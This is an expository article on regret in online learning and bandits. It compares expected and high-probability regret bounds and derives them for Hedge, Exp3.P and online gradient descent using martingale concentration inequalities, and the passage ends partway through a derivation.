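# High-probability and expected regret bounds in online learning and policy selection

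## Regret and the two kinds of guarantee

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequential decisions. In each round, a learner faces the same choice, incurs a loss for its pick, observes some of the result and tries to do better next time. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives three examples: a news website picks a headline to show each visitor, a shop picks a price for each customer, and an investor picks one stock every morning.

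Such a learner is usually judged by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best single choice over the same rounds. Theorists prove two kinds of upper limit on regret. An expected-regret bound limits the average regret over all possible runs. A high-probability bound limits the regret of a single run, except for a small chance of failure. The difference matters to anyone who can run the procedure only once, because two learners with the same average regret can differ enormously in their worst runs.

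### The game

A learner chooses among K actions in each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In round t, an opponent assigns every action i a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1. At the same time, the learner picks an action I_t, usually by sampling from probabilities computed from earlier rounds, and incurs the loss ℓ_t(I_t). The opponent is whatever produces the losses, such as a market, a stream of visitors or a real adversary. Some papers use rewards instead, which is equivalent if each loss is 1 minus the reward.

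The feedback the learner gets after acting makes a large difference. Under full feedback, the learner sees the loss of every action. The investor has full feedback because the day's change in every stock is public by evening. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The website has bandit feedback because it finds out whether the visitor clicked on the headline it showed, but learns nothing about the other headlines. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The shop learns more than it would under bandit feedback but less than under full feedback, since a sale at one price implies a sale at any lower price.

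Often the learner observes something, such as a patient's symptoms, before it chooses an action. It then makes sense to compare the learner with the best policy, where a policy is a rule that maps each observation to an action. The definitions below apply unchanged, with N policies in place of K actions.

A fixed, or oblivious, opponent sets the losses without regard to what the learner does, which is equivalent to choosing them all before the first round. An adaptive opponent can make each round's losses depend on the learner's earlier actions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a rigged casino whose owner watches how the gambler plays and resets the machines accordingly. A stochastic opponent is much milder. In every round, it draws each action's loss afresh from that action's fixed probability distribution.

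The learner has to randomise against an arbitrary opponent, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show with a simple construction. If the learner is deterministic, the opponent can predict its next move. When the learner is about to play action 1, the opponent gives action 2 a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. Otherwise, it gives action 1 a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. The learner therefore has a loss of 1 in every round and a total loss of T. Exactly one of actions 1 and 2 has zero loss in each round, so the better of the two has a total loss of at most T/2, and the learner's regret is at least T/2. Randomising prevents the opponent from predicting the learner's moves, but it also makes regret a random quantity, which is why there is more than one way to bound it.

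### Realised, expected, pseudo- and averaged regret

The realised regret is the figure for one run:

R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i)

Both sums run over the T rounds and use the losses that actually occurred. R_T cannot exceed T, but it can be negative because the learner may switch between actions, while the benchmark must use the same action in every round. For example, suppose two actions have losses (0, 1) in odd rounds and (1, 0) in even rounds. If T is even, each action has total loss T/2. A learner that happens to choose the zero-loss action in every round has regret −T/2.

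The expected regret is the mean of R_T over all the randomness, the learner's and the opponent's:

E[R_T] = E[ Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i) ]

The pseudo-regret takes the mean first and looks for the best action afterwards:

max_i E[ Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t) − Σ_t ℓ_t(i) ]

The pseudo-regret compares the learner with the action that is best on average, while the expected regret compares it with the action that turned out best in each run. The pseudo-regret never exceeds the expected regret. For example, suppose two actions each have a loss of 0 or 1 in every round, set by independent fair coin flips. Over T rounds, every learner has an average total loss of T/2, and so does each action, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But one action will usually end with a lower total loss than the other, and the realised regret compares the learner with that action. Over a million rounds, the lower total is on average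 about 282 below 500,000, so every learner has an expected regret of about 282. This expected regret grows like √T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that, for stochastic losses, one cannot in general bound the expected regret more tightly than order √T, while the pseudo-regret can be as small as order ln T.

The more actions there are, the more likely it is that chance makes at least one of them do much better than expected. Lykouris, Sridharan and Tardos (2017), in *Small-loss bounds for online learning with partial information*, compare this to throwing n balls into n bins, where the expected load of any particular bin is 1 but that of the fullest bin is of order ln n / ln ln n.

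The distinction matters little against a fixed opponent, because a pseudo-regret bound that holds for every fixed opponent also holds for the expected regret. Once the table of losses is fixed, the best action is no longer random, so taking the minimum before or after averaging gives the same result. If the opponent draws its table at random, the bound applies to each table it might draw, and so to the average over them. The coin example is consistent with this, because the pseudo-regret is zero only against that one random opponent, whereas a bound for every fixed opponent has to cover each individual table, including those in which one coin was lucky.

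Against an adaptive opponent the argument fails, and regret becomes harder to interpret. The benchmark is the total loss of action i on the sequence that occurred. If the learner had played i throughout, the casino owner would have seen different behaviour and might have set different losses. Regret is still well defined, but it no longer measures how much better off the learner would have been by always playing i.

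There is also a clash of vocabulary. In the stochastic case write μ(i) for the mean loss of action i and μ_min for the smallest of these means. The difference μ(i) − μ_min is the gap of action i. Adding up the gaps of the actions that the learner took gives

Σ_t ( μ(I_t) − μ_min )

which is still random, because the actions are. The mean of this sum of gaps is the pseudo-regret as defined above. Much of the stochastic-bandit literature, however, gives the name "pseudo-regret" to the random sum itself, and other authors simply call it regret. Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, do the latter in a setting with contexts. The sum of gaps leaves out luck in the losses and keeps only luck in which actions the learner took. It also cannot be negative, a property that matters further on.

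Averaged regret is regret divided by T, so a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is an averaged regret of 0.001. Dividing by T turns a regret term of √(T·ln(1/δ)) into √(ln(1/δ)/T), and a term of √T·ln(1/δ) into ln(1/δ)/√T.

### What each kind of bound promises

An expected-regret bound has the form E[R_T] ≤ B. A high-probability bound has the form

P( R_T ≤ B(δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability, the chance with which the bound may fail, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, set the two forms side by side and give the reason for wanting the high-probability one: an expected-regret bound carries no information on how closely the regret clusters around its mean. Typically B(δ) splits into a main term, which does not depend on δ, and a confidence term, which grows as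 δ shrinks.

A learner can have low expected regret and still occasionally have very large regret. Suppose one action has loss 0 in every round and another has loss 1. Before the first round, the learner picks the bad action with probability 1/√T and the good one otherwise, then plays that action for all T rounds. Its regret is T with probability 1/√T and 0 otherwise, so its expected regret is √T. At T = 10^6, that is 1,000, or only 0.001 per round, but on average one run in a thousand has the maximum regret of 10^6. The standard deviation of the regret is about 31,600, more than thirty times the mean. Expected regret cannot distinguish this learner from one whose regret is exactly 1,000 in every run.

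A high-probability bound can also hide the problem if δ is too large. The toy learner has zero regret in 99.9% of its runs, so the bound R_T ≤ 0 holds at δ = 0.01. The bad runs affect the bound only when δ is below 0.001, where the best possible bound jumps from 0 to a million.

High-probability bounds on the regret against each action can be combined into a bound on the regret against the best action. Suppose a learner's regret against each single action i stays below some B with probability at least 1 − δ′. The chance that at least one of the K bounds fails is at most Kδ′, so with probability at least 1 − Kδ′ they all hold, and the regret against the best action is also below B. Setting δ′ = δ/K makes this probability at least 1 − δ, and the only change to the bound is that ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ). Lykouris and colleagues use this step. Expected regret bounds can't be combined this way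 because, as the coins showed, a bound on the mean regret against each action does not bound the mean regret against the best of them.

### One δ or every δ

High-probability bounds also differ in whether the algorithm is tuned to δ. Under a fixed-δ bound, each δ has its own algorithm, with parameters set for that value. An all-δ bound holds at every δ for a single algorithm tuned without δ.

Exp3.P, an algorithm for bandit feedback, has a bound of each type. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's analysis, setting one of its parameters with the help of δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

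R_T ≤ 5.15·√(K·T·ln(K/δ))

while setting the same parameter without δ gives, for every δ,

R_T ≤ 5.15·√(K·T·ln K) + √(K·T/ln K)·ln(1/δ)

As δ shrinks, the fixed-δ bound grows like the square root of ln(1/δ), while the all-δ bound grows like ln(1/δ). Neu reports the same pattern for a related family of algorithms in *Explore no more* (2015). The bounds that hold for all δ simultaneously are linear in ln(1/δ), and the dependence improves to a square root if the algorithm can use a δ given in advance.

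The all-δ bound can be smaller than the fixed-δ bound. For Exp3.P with K = 10, T = 10^6 and δ = 0.001, the all-δ bound is about 39,100 and the fixed-δ bound about 49,400. The proof of the fixed-δ bound adds up several terms, only some of which contain δ, and then simplifies the sum by putting the larger logarithm on all of them. With these constants, the all-δ bound is smaller until δ falls to roughly 10^−16. The two bounds grow at different rates as δ shrinks, but the published constants can hide this over the whole range of δ used in practice.

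There is another way to look at an all-δ bound. Suppose that R_T exceeds a + b·ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ, for every δ between 0 and 1. Put x = b·ln(1/δ), so that δ = e^(−x/b). The same statement now reads

P( R_T > a + x ) ≤ e^(−x/b) for every x > 0

This limits the entire upper tail of the regret, whereas a fixed-δ bound limits it at only one point. In *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) criticize most existing analyses in reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions also change the state it faces next, for giving only fixed-δ bounds. The user of such a bound has to choose δ beforehand, but someone working on healthcare decisions or on robots among people would want to know about all the large values of regret. Khodadadian and Moharrami's theorems bound P(R ≥ x) as a function of x.

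### From an expected bound to a high-probability bound

Markov's inequality is the generic tool. If a random quantity R is never negative, then P(R ≥ x) ≤ E[R]/x for every x > 0, because the runs with R ≥ x alone contribute at least x·P(R ≥ x) to the mean. Choosing x = E[R]/δ gives

R < E[R]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ

The factor 1/δ grows quickly as δ shrinks. If expected regret is 1,000 over a million rounds, the bound is 20,000 at 95% confidence and 1,000,000 at 99.9% confidence. The second bound guarantees nothing, because regret cannot exceed T. No argument can give a better bound from the mean alone, because the toy learner has mean regret 1,000 and reaches 1,000,000 with probability 0.001, which makes Markov's inequality exact for it.

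Markov's inequality also requires R to be nonnegative. The sum of gaps meets this condition, so Li and colleagues can apply the inequality to their expected-regret bounds, which they do to show how poor the result is. Realised regret does not meet it. For example, a learner facing the alternating losses described earlier could toss one fair coin at the start. On heads it alternates in step with the pattern and incurs no loss; on tails it alternates out of step and incurs a loss of 1 in every round. Its realised regret is −T/2 or +T/2 with equal probability, so its expected regret is 0. Applying Markov's inequality here would wrongly imply that the regret is almost never positive, when it is T/2 in half of all runs. The inequality does hold for the positive part of the regret, max(R_T, 0), but a bound on E[R_T] does not bound E[max(R_T, 0)], since large negative values can cancel large positive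 ones. Standard bandit algorithms also produce negative regret in some runs, so the problem is not limited to this example.

To get ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ one needs more than the mean. Li and colleagues' proof, like many others, applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. Suppose the analysis delivers a quantity U with E[e^U] ≤ 1. Then

P( U > ln(1/δ) ) = P( e^U > 1/δ ) ≤ δ·E[e^U] ≤ δ

At δ = 0.001 the factor of 1,000 has shrunk to an added 6.9. All the work lies in showing that some suitably scaled version of the regret has such an exponential mean. Li and colleagues do this for feel-good Thompson sampling, a method that draws a plausible reward function at random, with a preference for optimistic ones, and acts on it. When rewards are linear in d features, their bound has a main term of order d·√T·ln(2T) and a confidence term of order √T·ln(1/δ). Earlier analyses of the two standard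 variants of this method had covered only the expectation. (Another route is to run about log₂(1/δ) independent copies, as in *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020); at least one copy then does well with probability 1 − δ, though it remains to find out which.)

### From a high-probability bound to an expected bound

This direction is easier, because losses between 0 and 1 cap the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most B(δ), and in the remaining runs it is at most T. For B(δ) ≥ 0 this gives

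E[R_T] ≤ B(δ) + δ·T

Setting δ = 1/T makes the last term equal to 1, so the failures add at most one unit to the expected regret over the whole game. The bound still holds when regret is negative, since negative regret only lowers the left-hand side. If losses were unbounded, the rare failures could add arbitrarily large regret and the argument would fail.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues use this conversion for learners that first search for the best action and then commit to it. If the search picks the wrong action with probability at most 1/T, and the mistake adds regret of at most order T, it contributes at most order 1 to the expected regret. The conversion is still routine. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see only which of two options wins a comparison. It first shows that the algorithm keeps the best option with probability at least 1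 − 1/(2T), and the resulting bound on expected regret ends in "+ 1".

The one unit is not the full price, however, because B(1/T) contains ln T where B(δ) had ln(1/δ). An all-δ bound avoids that. Start from the tail form, P(R_T > a + x) ≤ e^(−x/b), and use the fact that the mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of its tail. Applied to the part of the regret above a, this gives

E[R_T] ≤ a + ∫₀^∞ P( R_T > a + x ) dx ≤ a + ∫₀^∞ e^(−x/b) dx = a + b

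So ln(1/δ) becomes 1. If the confidence term is b·√(ln(1/δ)) instead, the tail falls off like e^(−x²/b²) and the integral is about 0.89·b. This calculation doesn't work with a fixed-δ bound, because it requires a bound on one algorithm's tail at every x, and the fixed-δ theorem bounds each algorithm's tail only at the point that algorithm was tuned for.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi obtain their expected-regret bound for Exp3.P by such an integration. The bound also holds against adaptive opponents, where a pseudo-regret bound would not be enough. In the example with 10 actions and a million rounds, a is about 24,700 and b is about 2,080. Substituting δ = 1/T into the all-δ bound and adding 1 gives an upper bound of about 53,500 on the expected regret, while integrating the same bound gives about 26,800.

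## Full feedback: the deviation term of order √(ln(1/δ)/T)

Under full feedback, a high-probability regret bound is only slightly larger than an expected-regret bound. The standard algorithm, Hedge, keeps its expected loss close to the loss of the best policy on every sequence of losses. The only other source of regret is the randomness of drawing one action in each round. With probability at least 1 − δ, this randomness adds at most √(T·ln(1/δ)/2) to the regret, or √(ln(1/δ)/(2T)) per round.

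### Hedge

Hedge, or exponential weights, goes back to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. It chooses among N policies. Because the learner sees the loss of every action, it can compute what each policy would have lost. Let ℓ_t(i) be the loss in round t of the action that policy i recommends. If there is one policy for each of the K actions, and each policy always plays its own action, then N = K. The algorithm runs as follows.

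1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. In round t, divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are the probabilities p_t(i).
3. Draw a policy I_t with these probabilities and take the action it recommends.
4. Observe the losses, multiply the weight of each policy i by e^(−η·ℓ_t(i)), and return to step 2.

A policy with total loss L has weight e^(−ηL), where η > 0 is the learning rate. With η = 0.00235, a suitable rate for two policies and a million rounds, a policy whose total loss is 1,000 higher than the leader's has about a tenth of the leader's weight.

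The mean loss of Hedge in round t, given its probabilities, is m_t = Σ_i p_t(i)·ℓ_t(i). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that on every sequence of losses

Σ_t m_t − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i) ≤ ln N/η + η·T/8

The proof follows the total weight W_t after t rounds, which starts at W_0 = N. At the end, W_T is at least the weight of the best policy, e^(−ηL*), where L* is the best policy's total loss. In between, each round multiplies the total weight by Σ_i p_t(i)·e^(−η·ℓ_t(i)), which is the mean of e^(−ηX) when X is the loss of a policy drawn from p_t. Hoeffding's lemma limits this mean. If X has mean m and always lies in an interval of length 1, then for every number s

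E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(s·m + s²/8)

With s = −η, each round therefore multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−η·m_t + η²/8). Multiplying over all rounds and comparing with the lower limit gives

e^(−ηL*) ≤ W_T ≤ N·e^(−η·Σ_t m_t + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and dividing by η yields the bound.

A high learning rate shrinks ln N/η because the learner abandons bad policies sooner, but it raises η·T/8 because the learner also reacts to noise. The two terms are equal at η = √(8·ln N/T), where the bound becomes √(T·ln N/2). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives a simpler proof that replaces Hoeffding's lemma with a cruder inequality, and its bound, √(2T·ln N), is twice as large.

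The constant in √(T·ln N/2) is the best possible when N and T are large. In the coin-flip example of the previous section, with N policies instead of two, the luckiest policy's total loss is about √(T·ln N/2) below every learner's mean total loss. Seldin calls such a close match between an upper and a lower bound "an extremely rare case".

Many texts define regret under full feedback with the mean losses m_t, and the bound above then needs no deviation term. Krishnamurthy's course notes *Lecture 17* (2017) use this definition for full feedback and switch to the loss of the drawn action for bandit feedback. A bound stated without δ may therefore apply to a learner that incurs the average loss, such as an investor who splits money across stocks, rather than to one that must pick a single action.

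### The luck of the draw

A learner that picks a single action incurs ℓ_t(I_t) instead of m_t. Write V_t = ℓ_t(I_t) − m_t for the difference. The realised regret then splits into two parts:

R_T = [ Σ_t m_t − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i) ] + Σ_t V_t

Hedge's bound applies to the bracketed term on any sequence, including one produced by an adaptive opponent. That leaves the sum of the V_t. Given everything before the draw in round t, V_t has mean zero, so the V_t form a martingale difference sequence.

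This relies on the opponent not knowing the draw when it sets the losses. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) lets the opponent use the learner's current probabilities and all earlier draws, but requires the current draw to use fresh randomness. An opponent that could see the draw could force a regret of at least T/2, as it can against a deterministic learner.

The V_t do not depend on which policy is best, so a single bound on their sum covers the regret against all N policies at once. No union bound over the policies is needed, which is why the confidence term contains ln(1/δ) instead of ln(N/δ).

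### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

The inequality, which dates from papers by Hoeffding in 1963 and Azuma in 1967, limits the sum of the V_t:

P( Σ_t V_t > x ) ≤ e^(−2x²/T) for every x > 0

The proof has three steps. The first concerns the exponential of the sum S = V_1 + … + V_T. Suppose the first T − 1 rounds are over. The earlier differences are then fixed numbers, and only V_T is still random. It has mean zero and lies between −m_T and 1 − m_T, an interval of length 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the mean of e^(sV_T) is at most e^(s²/8). Hence

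E[e^(sS)] ≤ e^(s²/8)·E[e^(s(V_1 + … + V_(T−1)))]

Repeating the step for round T − 1, then T − 2, and so on down to the first round gives E[e^(sS)] ≤ e^(s²T/8).

The second step applies Markov's inequality to this exponential, as in the previous section. For any s > 0,

P( S > x ) ≤ e^(−sx)·E[e^(sS)] ≤ e^(−sx + s²T/8)

The third step is to minimize the exponent over s. The minimum is at s = 4x/T, where the exponent equals −4x²/T + 2x²/T = −2x²/T.

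Setting e^(−2x²/T) equal to δ gives x = √(T·ln(1/δ)/2). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi add this to the bound on the mean losses and obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ √(T·ln N/2) + √(T·ln(1/δ)/2)

Dividing by T gives the bound on averaged regret:

R_T/T ≤ √(ln N/(2T)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2T))

The two terms have the same form because both proofs use Hoeffding's lemma and optimize the exponent in the same way. The terms are equal when δ = 1/N. For 10 policies, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the main term is 1,073 and the confidence term is 1,858, so with probability at least 0.999 the regret is at most about 2,930, or 0.0029 per round.

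Papers often use a looser version of the inequality. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) combines exponential weights with Azuma's inequality in the form c·√(2T·ln(2/δ)), where c bounds the absolute value of each difference. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) uses an equivalent form. With c = 1 and the same T and δ as before, this gives 3,899 instead of 1,858. Most of the gap arises because this form allows each difference to range over [−1, 1], an interval of length 2, while V_t can only range over an interval of length 1. The rest comes from the 2 inside the logarithm, which covers deviations in both directions, though a regret bound needs only one.

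### Why √T, and why the logarithm is under the root

The sum of T differences could be as large as T, but good and bad draws partly cancel. When V_t is drawn, every earlier V_s is fixed, so the product V_s·V_t has mean zero. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances. A quantity confined to an interval of length 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the sum has a variance of at most T/4 and a standard deviation of at most √T/2, which is 500 for a million rounds. The toy learner of the previous section drew only once and kept the result for all T rounds, so nothing could cancel, and its regret sometimes reached the maximum of T.

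ln(1/δ) appears under a square root because of the shape of the tail. A normal variable Z with mean zero and variance T/4 satisfies E[e^(sZ)] = e^(s²T/8), so the first step of the proof shows that the exponential moments of S are no larger than those of Z. The tail of Z falls like e^(−2x²/T), so x must grow in proportion to √(ln(1/δ)) as δ shrinks. Reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles ln(1/δ) but multiplies the confidence term only by √2, from 1,858 to 2,628. If the tail fell like e^(−x/b), the confidence term would double.

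### No tuning for δ

The learning rate does not appear in the confidence term because the inequality uses only the fact that V_t lies in an interval of length 1, which holds for any probabilities. Hedge with η = √(8·ln N/T) is tuned without δ, and its bound holds for every δ with a confidence term that grows like √(ln(1/δ)), whereas the all-δ bound for Exp3.P in the previous section grows like ln(1/δ).

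Changes to the algorithm likewise affect only the main term. If the learner does not know T in advance, it can use η_t = √(8·ln N/t) in round t. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that this roughly doubles the main term and leaves the confidence term unchanged. They also analyse follow the perturbed leader, which adds fresh random noise to each policy's total loss in every round and follows the policy with the lowest sum. With a suitable amount of noise, its main term is 2√(TN), much larger than Hedge's when N is large, but its confidence term is again √(T·ln(1/δ)/2). Their general result covers any learner whose probabilities depend only on past losses and not on its own past draws. Bandit feedback violates this condition because the draws determine which losses the learner sees, so its probabilities depend on them.

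A larger set of policies also raises only the main term. Suppose there are 10 actions and the learner is compared with the best strategy that changes its action at most four times in a million rounds. There are about 2.7·10^27 such strategies. Treating each as a policy raises the main term from 1,073 to about 5,620, while the confidence term at δ = 0.001 stays at 1,858. Keeping a separate weight for each strategy would be infeasible, but there are efficient ways to run the algorithm for this class.

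The inequality also holds, with the same right-hand side, for the largest of the partial sums V_1 + … + V_t. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the randomness of the draws adds at most √(T·ln(1/δ)/2) at every round up to T.

### When the term is real

Take two policies with the alternating losses of the previous section, (0, 1) in odd rounds and (1, 0) in even rounds, for a million rounds. The weights are equal after every even round and differ by a factor of e^(−η), about 0.998, after every odd round. Hedge's probabilities stay within 0.0006 of one half, so its loss in each round is almost exactly a fair coin flip.

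After each odd round Hedge leans slightly towards the policy that has just done better, which is about to do worse. This adds about 294 to its mean total loss, half the bound of √(T·ln 2/2) = 589. The coin flips add a nearly normal fluctuation with a standard deviation of 500. In one run in a thousand, the realised regret is above roughly 294 + 3.09·500 ≈ 1,840, while the theorem's limit at δ = 0.001 is 2,447. So a large part of the confidence term is unavoidable for this algorithm on these losses. The factor of 3.09 comes from the normal distribution, and for very small δ it approaches the inequality's factor of √(2·ln(1/δ)).

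Suppose instead that one policy has loss 0 in every round and the other has loss 1. Hedge soon puts nearly all its probability on the good policy, so its draws become almost deterministic. Its mean regret is about 295, but the standard deviation is now about 15. The limit at δ = 0.001 is still 2,447 because the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses only the range of each difference. Inequalities that use the variance give much smaller limits here.

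The term disappears if the learner can act on an average of the policies. Suppose that N forecasters each state a chance of rain between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). The learner can announce the average of the N forecasts, weighted by p_t, instead of drawing one of them. The loss is convex in the forecast, meaning that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The learner's loss is therefore at most m_t, and its regret is at most √(T·ln N/2) in every run. Likewise, an investor who faced the alternating losses above and split the money between two stocks in Hedge's proportions would have a regret of 294 every time. A website choosing between headlines can't do this, because it can't show a weighted average of two headlines.

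This also requires exact feedback. If the learner sees each loss with random measurement error, Hedge's bound applies to the measured losses, and the true totals differ from the measured ones by a sum of errors. When those errors are martingale differences, the bound again includes a confidence term, even though the learner makes no random draw. The term is usually a little larger than before, with ln(N/δ) or similar in place of ln(1/δ), because each policy has its own errors and needs a separate bound.

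### Building δ into the algorithm

Luo and Schapire (2014), in *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting*, derive a high-probability bound without the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. They represent each policy as a chip on a line. In every round, the chip moves by its policy's loss minus the loss of the drawn policy, so a chip that ends far to the left belongs to a policy that did much better than the learner.

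For exponential weights, the argument amounts to the following. Let r_t(i) be the realised regret against policy i after t rounds, and consider the sum Σ_i e^(η·r_t(i)), which starts at N. Hedge's probabilities are proportional to the terms of this sum, since r_t(i) is the learner's total loss, which is the same for every i, minus the total loss of policy i. As a result, the upward and downward movements balance on average, and the mean of the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(η²/2) per round. If the regret against any policy exceeds x at the end, the sum exceeds e^(ηx), so by Markov's inequality

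P( R_T > x ) ≤ N·e^(η²T/2 − ηx)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives x = ln(N/δ)/η + η·T/2. The best learning rate is now η = √(2·ln(N/δ)/T), and with probability at least 1 − δ

R_T ≤ √(2T·ln(N/δ))

Luo and Schapire call this "basically the same bound" as the standard one. It has the same order but is always between √2 and 2 times as large. For 10 policies, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, it is 4,292, compared with 2,931 for the standard bound. It is a fixed-δ bound because the learning rate contains δ, which Luo and Schapire call a drawback.

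Without δ in the learning rate, this argument gives a worse dependence on δ. With η = √(2·ln N/T), the limit becomes

√(2T·ln N) + √(T/(2·ln N))·ln(1/δ)

which is linear in ln(1/δ), like the all-δ bound for Exp3.P. Here the linear growth is an artefact of the proof. The algorithm is still Hedge, and the Azuma–Hoeffding argument applies to it at any learning rate and gives a square root. Luo and Schapire avoid the problem within their own framework by changing the weights. Their algorithm NormalHedge.DT has no parameter to tune, and its bound, of order √(T·ln(N/δ) + T·ln ln T), holds for every δ.

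## How the size and tails of the noise change the term

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound of the previous section depends only on the range of each random difference, but the variance and tails of the noise can also change the confidence term a great deal. A small variance shrinks it. If the variance also falls as the learner improves, the term in averaged regret drops from order √(ln(1/δ)/T) to order ln(1/δ)/T. Heavy tails, which make very large errors fairly common, can make the term grow like a power of 1/δ.

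### Freedman's inequality

Freedman (1975), in *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales*, extended an inequality of Bernstein from independent variables to martingale differences. Let V_1, …, V_T be martingale differences with absolute value at most b. The conditional variance of V_t is the mean of V_t² given everything that happened before it, and Q is the sum of the conditional variances. For all positive x and v,

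P( Σ_t V_t ≥ x and Q ≤ v ) ≤ exp( −x² / (2v + 2bx/3) )

If Q never exceeds v, solving for x gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_t V_t ≤ √(2v·ln(1/δ)) + (2b/3)·ln(1/δ)

(The exact solution of the quadratic, which *High Probability Bounds for Stochastic Subgradient Schemes with Heavy Tailed Noise* (2022) uses, is slightly smaller.)

The first term is what a normal variable with variance v would produce. The second is needed because a difference with a tiny variance can still occasionally jump by b. Suppose that in each of a million rounds V_t is close to 1 with probability one in a million and close to 0 otherwise. The variances add up to about 1, but the sum of the V_t reaches 4 with probability 0.004, whereas a normal variable with variance 1 does so with probability 0.00003. *Gaussian martingale inequality applies to random functions and maxima of empirical processes* (2017) points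 out that Freedman's inequality therefore gives no normal tail in general, though it is tighter than Azuma–Hoeffding for moderate deviations.

In the previous section's example of Hedge with one perfect policy and one that always loses, Azuma–Hoeffding gave a confidence term of 1,858 at δ = 0.001. Freedman's inequality gives 59 because Q is only about 212 there. Even when Q is at its maximum of T/4, Freedman's inequality gives 1,863, only slightly more than Azuma–Hoeffding.

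The proof differs from that of Azuma–Hoeffding in one step. Hoeffding's lemma gives way to a version that uses the variance. If V has mean zero, variance at most q and absolute value at most b, then for 0 < s < 3/b

E[e^(sV)] ≤ exp( s²·q / (2 − 2sb/3) )

Applying this round by round, and then Markov's inequality to the exponential, shows that for any s fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

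Σ_t V_t ≤ s·Q / (2 − 2sb/3) + ln(1/δ)/s

This form does not need an upper limit on Q, which matters because Q is often random.

### Online gradient descent and ln T regret

A smaller confidence term is most valuable when the main term is small too. The standard example comes from online convex optimization. In each round the learner picks a point x_t from a convex set, such as a forecast or a division of money among stocks, and an opponent then reveals a convex loss function f_t. Write x* for the best fixed point. Online gradient descent moves each time against the gradient g_t, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

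x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − η_t·g_t )

where η_t is the step size and Π returns the nearest point of the set.

A loss is α-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative α. Formally, for all points x and y,

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (α/2)·|y − x|²

If no gradient is longer than G, then online gradient descent with step size 1/(αt) satisfies

R_T ≤ (G²/2α)·(1 + ln T)

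The result goes back to Hazan and colleagues, and the proof is short. The map Π never increases the distance to x*, so

|x_{t+1} − x*|² ≤ |x_t − x*|² − 2η_t·g_t·(x_t − x*) + η_t²·|g_t|²

This limits g_t·(x_t − x*), and by strong convexity the regret of round t is at most g_t·(x_t − x*) − (α/2)·|x_t − x*|². With η_t = 1/(αt), summing over the rounds cancels every squared distance except the last, which has a negative sign and can be dropped. The total regret is therefore at most Σ_t |g_t|²/(2αt), and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + ln T.

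For example, a forecaster might announce a chance of rain x_t between 0 and 1 each day and lose (x_t − y_t)², where y_t is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Here α = 2 and G = 2, and the step reduces to forecasting the average of all past outcomes. The regret over a million days is at most 1 + ln(10^6) ≈ 14.8 for any sequence of rainy and dry days. The bound has no confidence term because the forecaster makes no random draws and sees exact gradients.

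### When the variance shrinks with the regret

Randomness matters again if we judge the forecasts by their mean loss rather than their loss on the days that occurred. Suppose it rains each day independently with probability θ. The mean loss of a forecast x is then (x − θ)² + θ(1 − θ), so θ is the best forecast and (x − θ)² is the excess loss of x. Let S be the total excess loss over T days. Like the sum of gaps in the first section, S is never negative.

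Kakade and Tewari (2008), in *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms*, bound S for any strongly convex losses with a common mean F. Let w be the point with the smallest mean loss, and write

V_t = [ F(x_t) − F(w) ] − [ f_t(x_t) − f_t(w) ]

The second bracket sums to at most R_T over the rounds, so S ≤ R_T + Σ_t V_t. Applying Azuma–Hoeffding to the martingale differences V_t would add a term of order √T, which is far larger than a regret of order ln T.

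Kakade and Tewari avoid this by looking at the variance. A loss whose gradient is at most G changes by at most G·|x_t − w| between x_t and w, so the conditional variance of V_t is at most G²·|x_t − w|². By strong convexity, a point far from w must also have a large excess loss, and |x_t − w|² is at most (4/α)·(F(x_t) − F(w)). Combining the two and adding up the rounds gives

Q ≤ c·S with c = 4G²/α

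So the noise in the difference between the two losses is small whenever the learner is doing well. Studying f_t(x_t) alone would not have been enough, because the loss at a fixed point keeps fluctuating however good the point is.

Putting Q ≤ c·S into Freedman's inequality leaves S on both sides:

S ≤ R_T + √(2c·S·ln(1/δ)) + (2b/3)·ln(1/δ)

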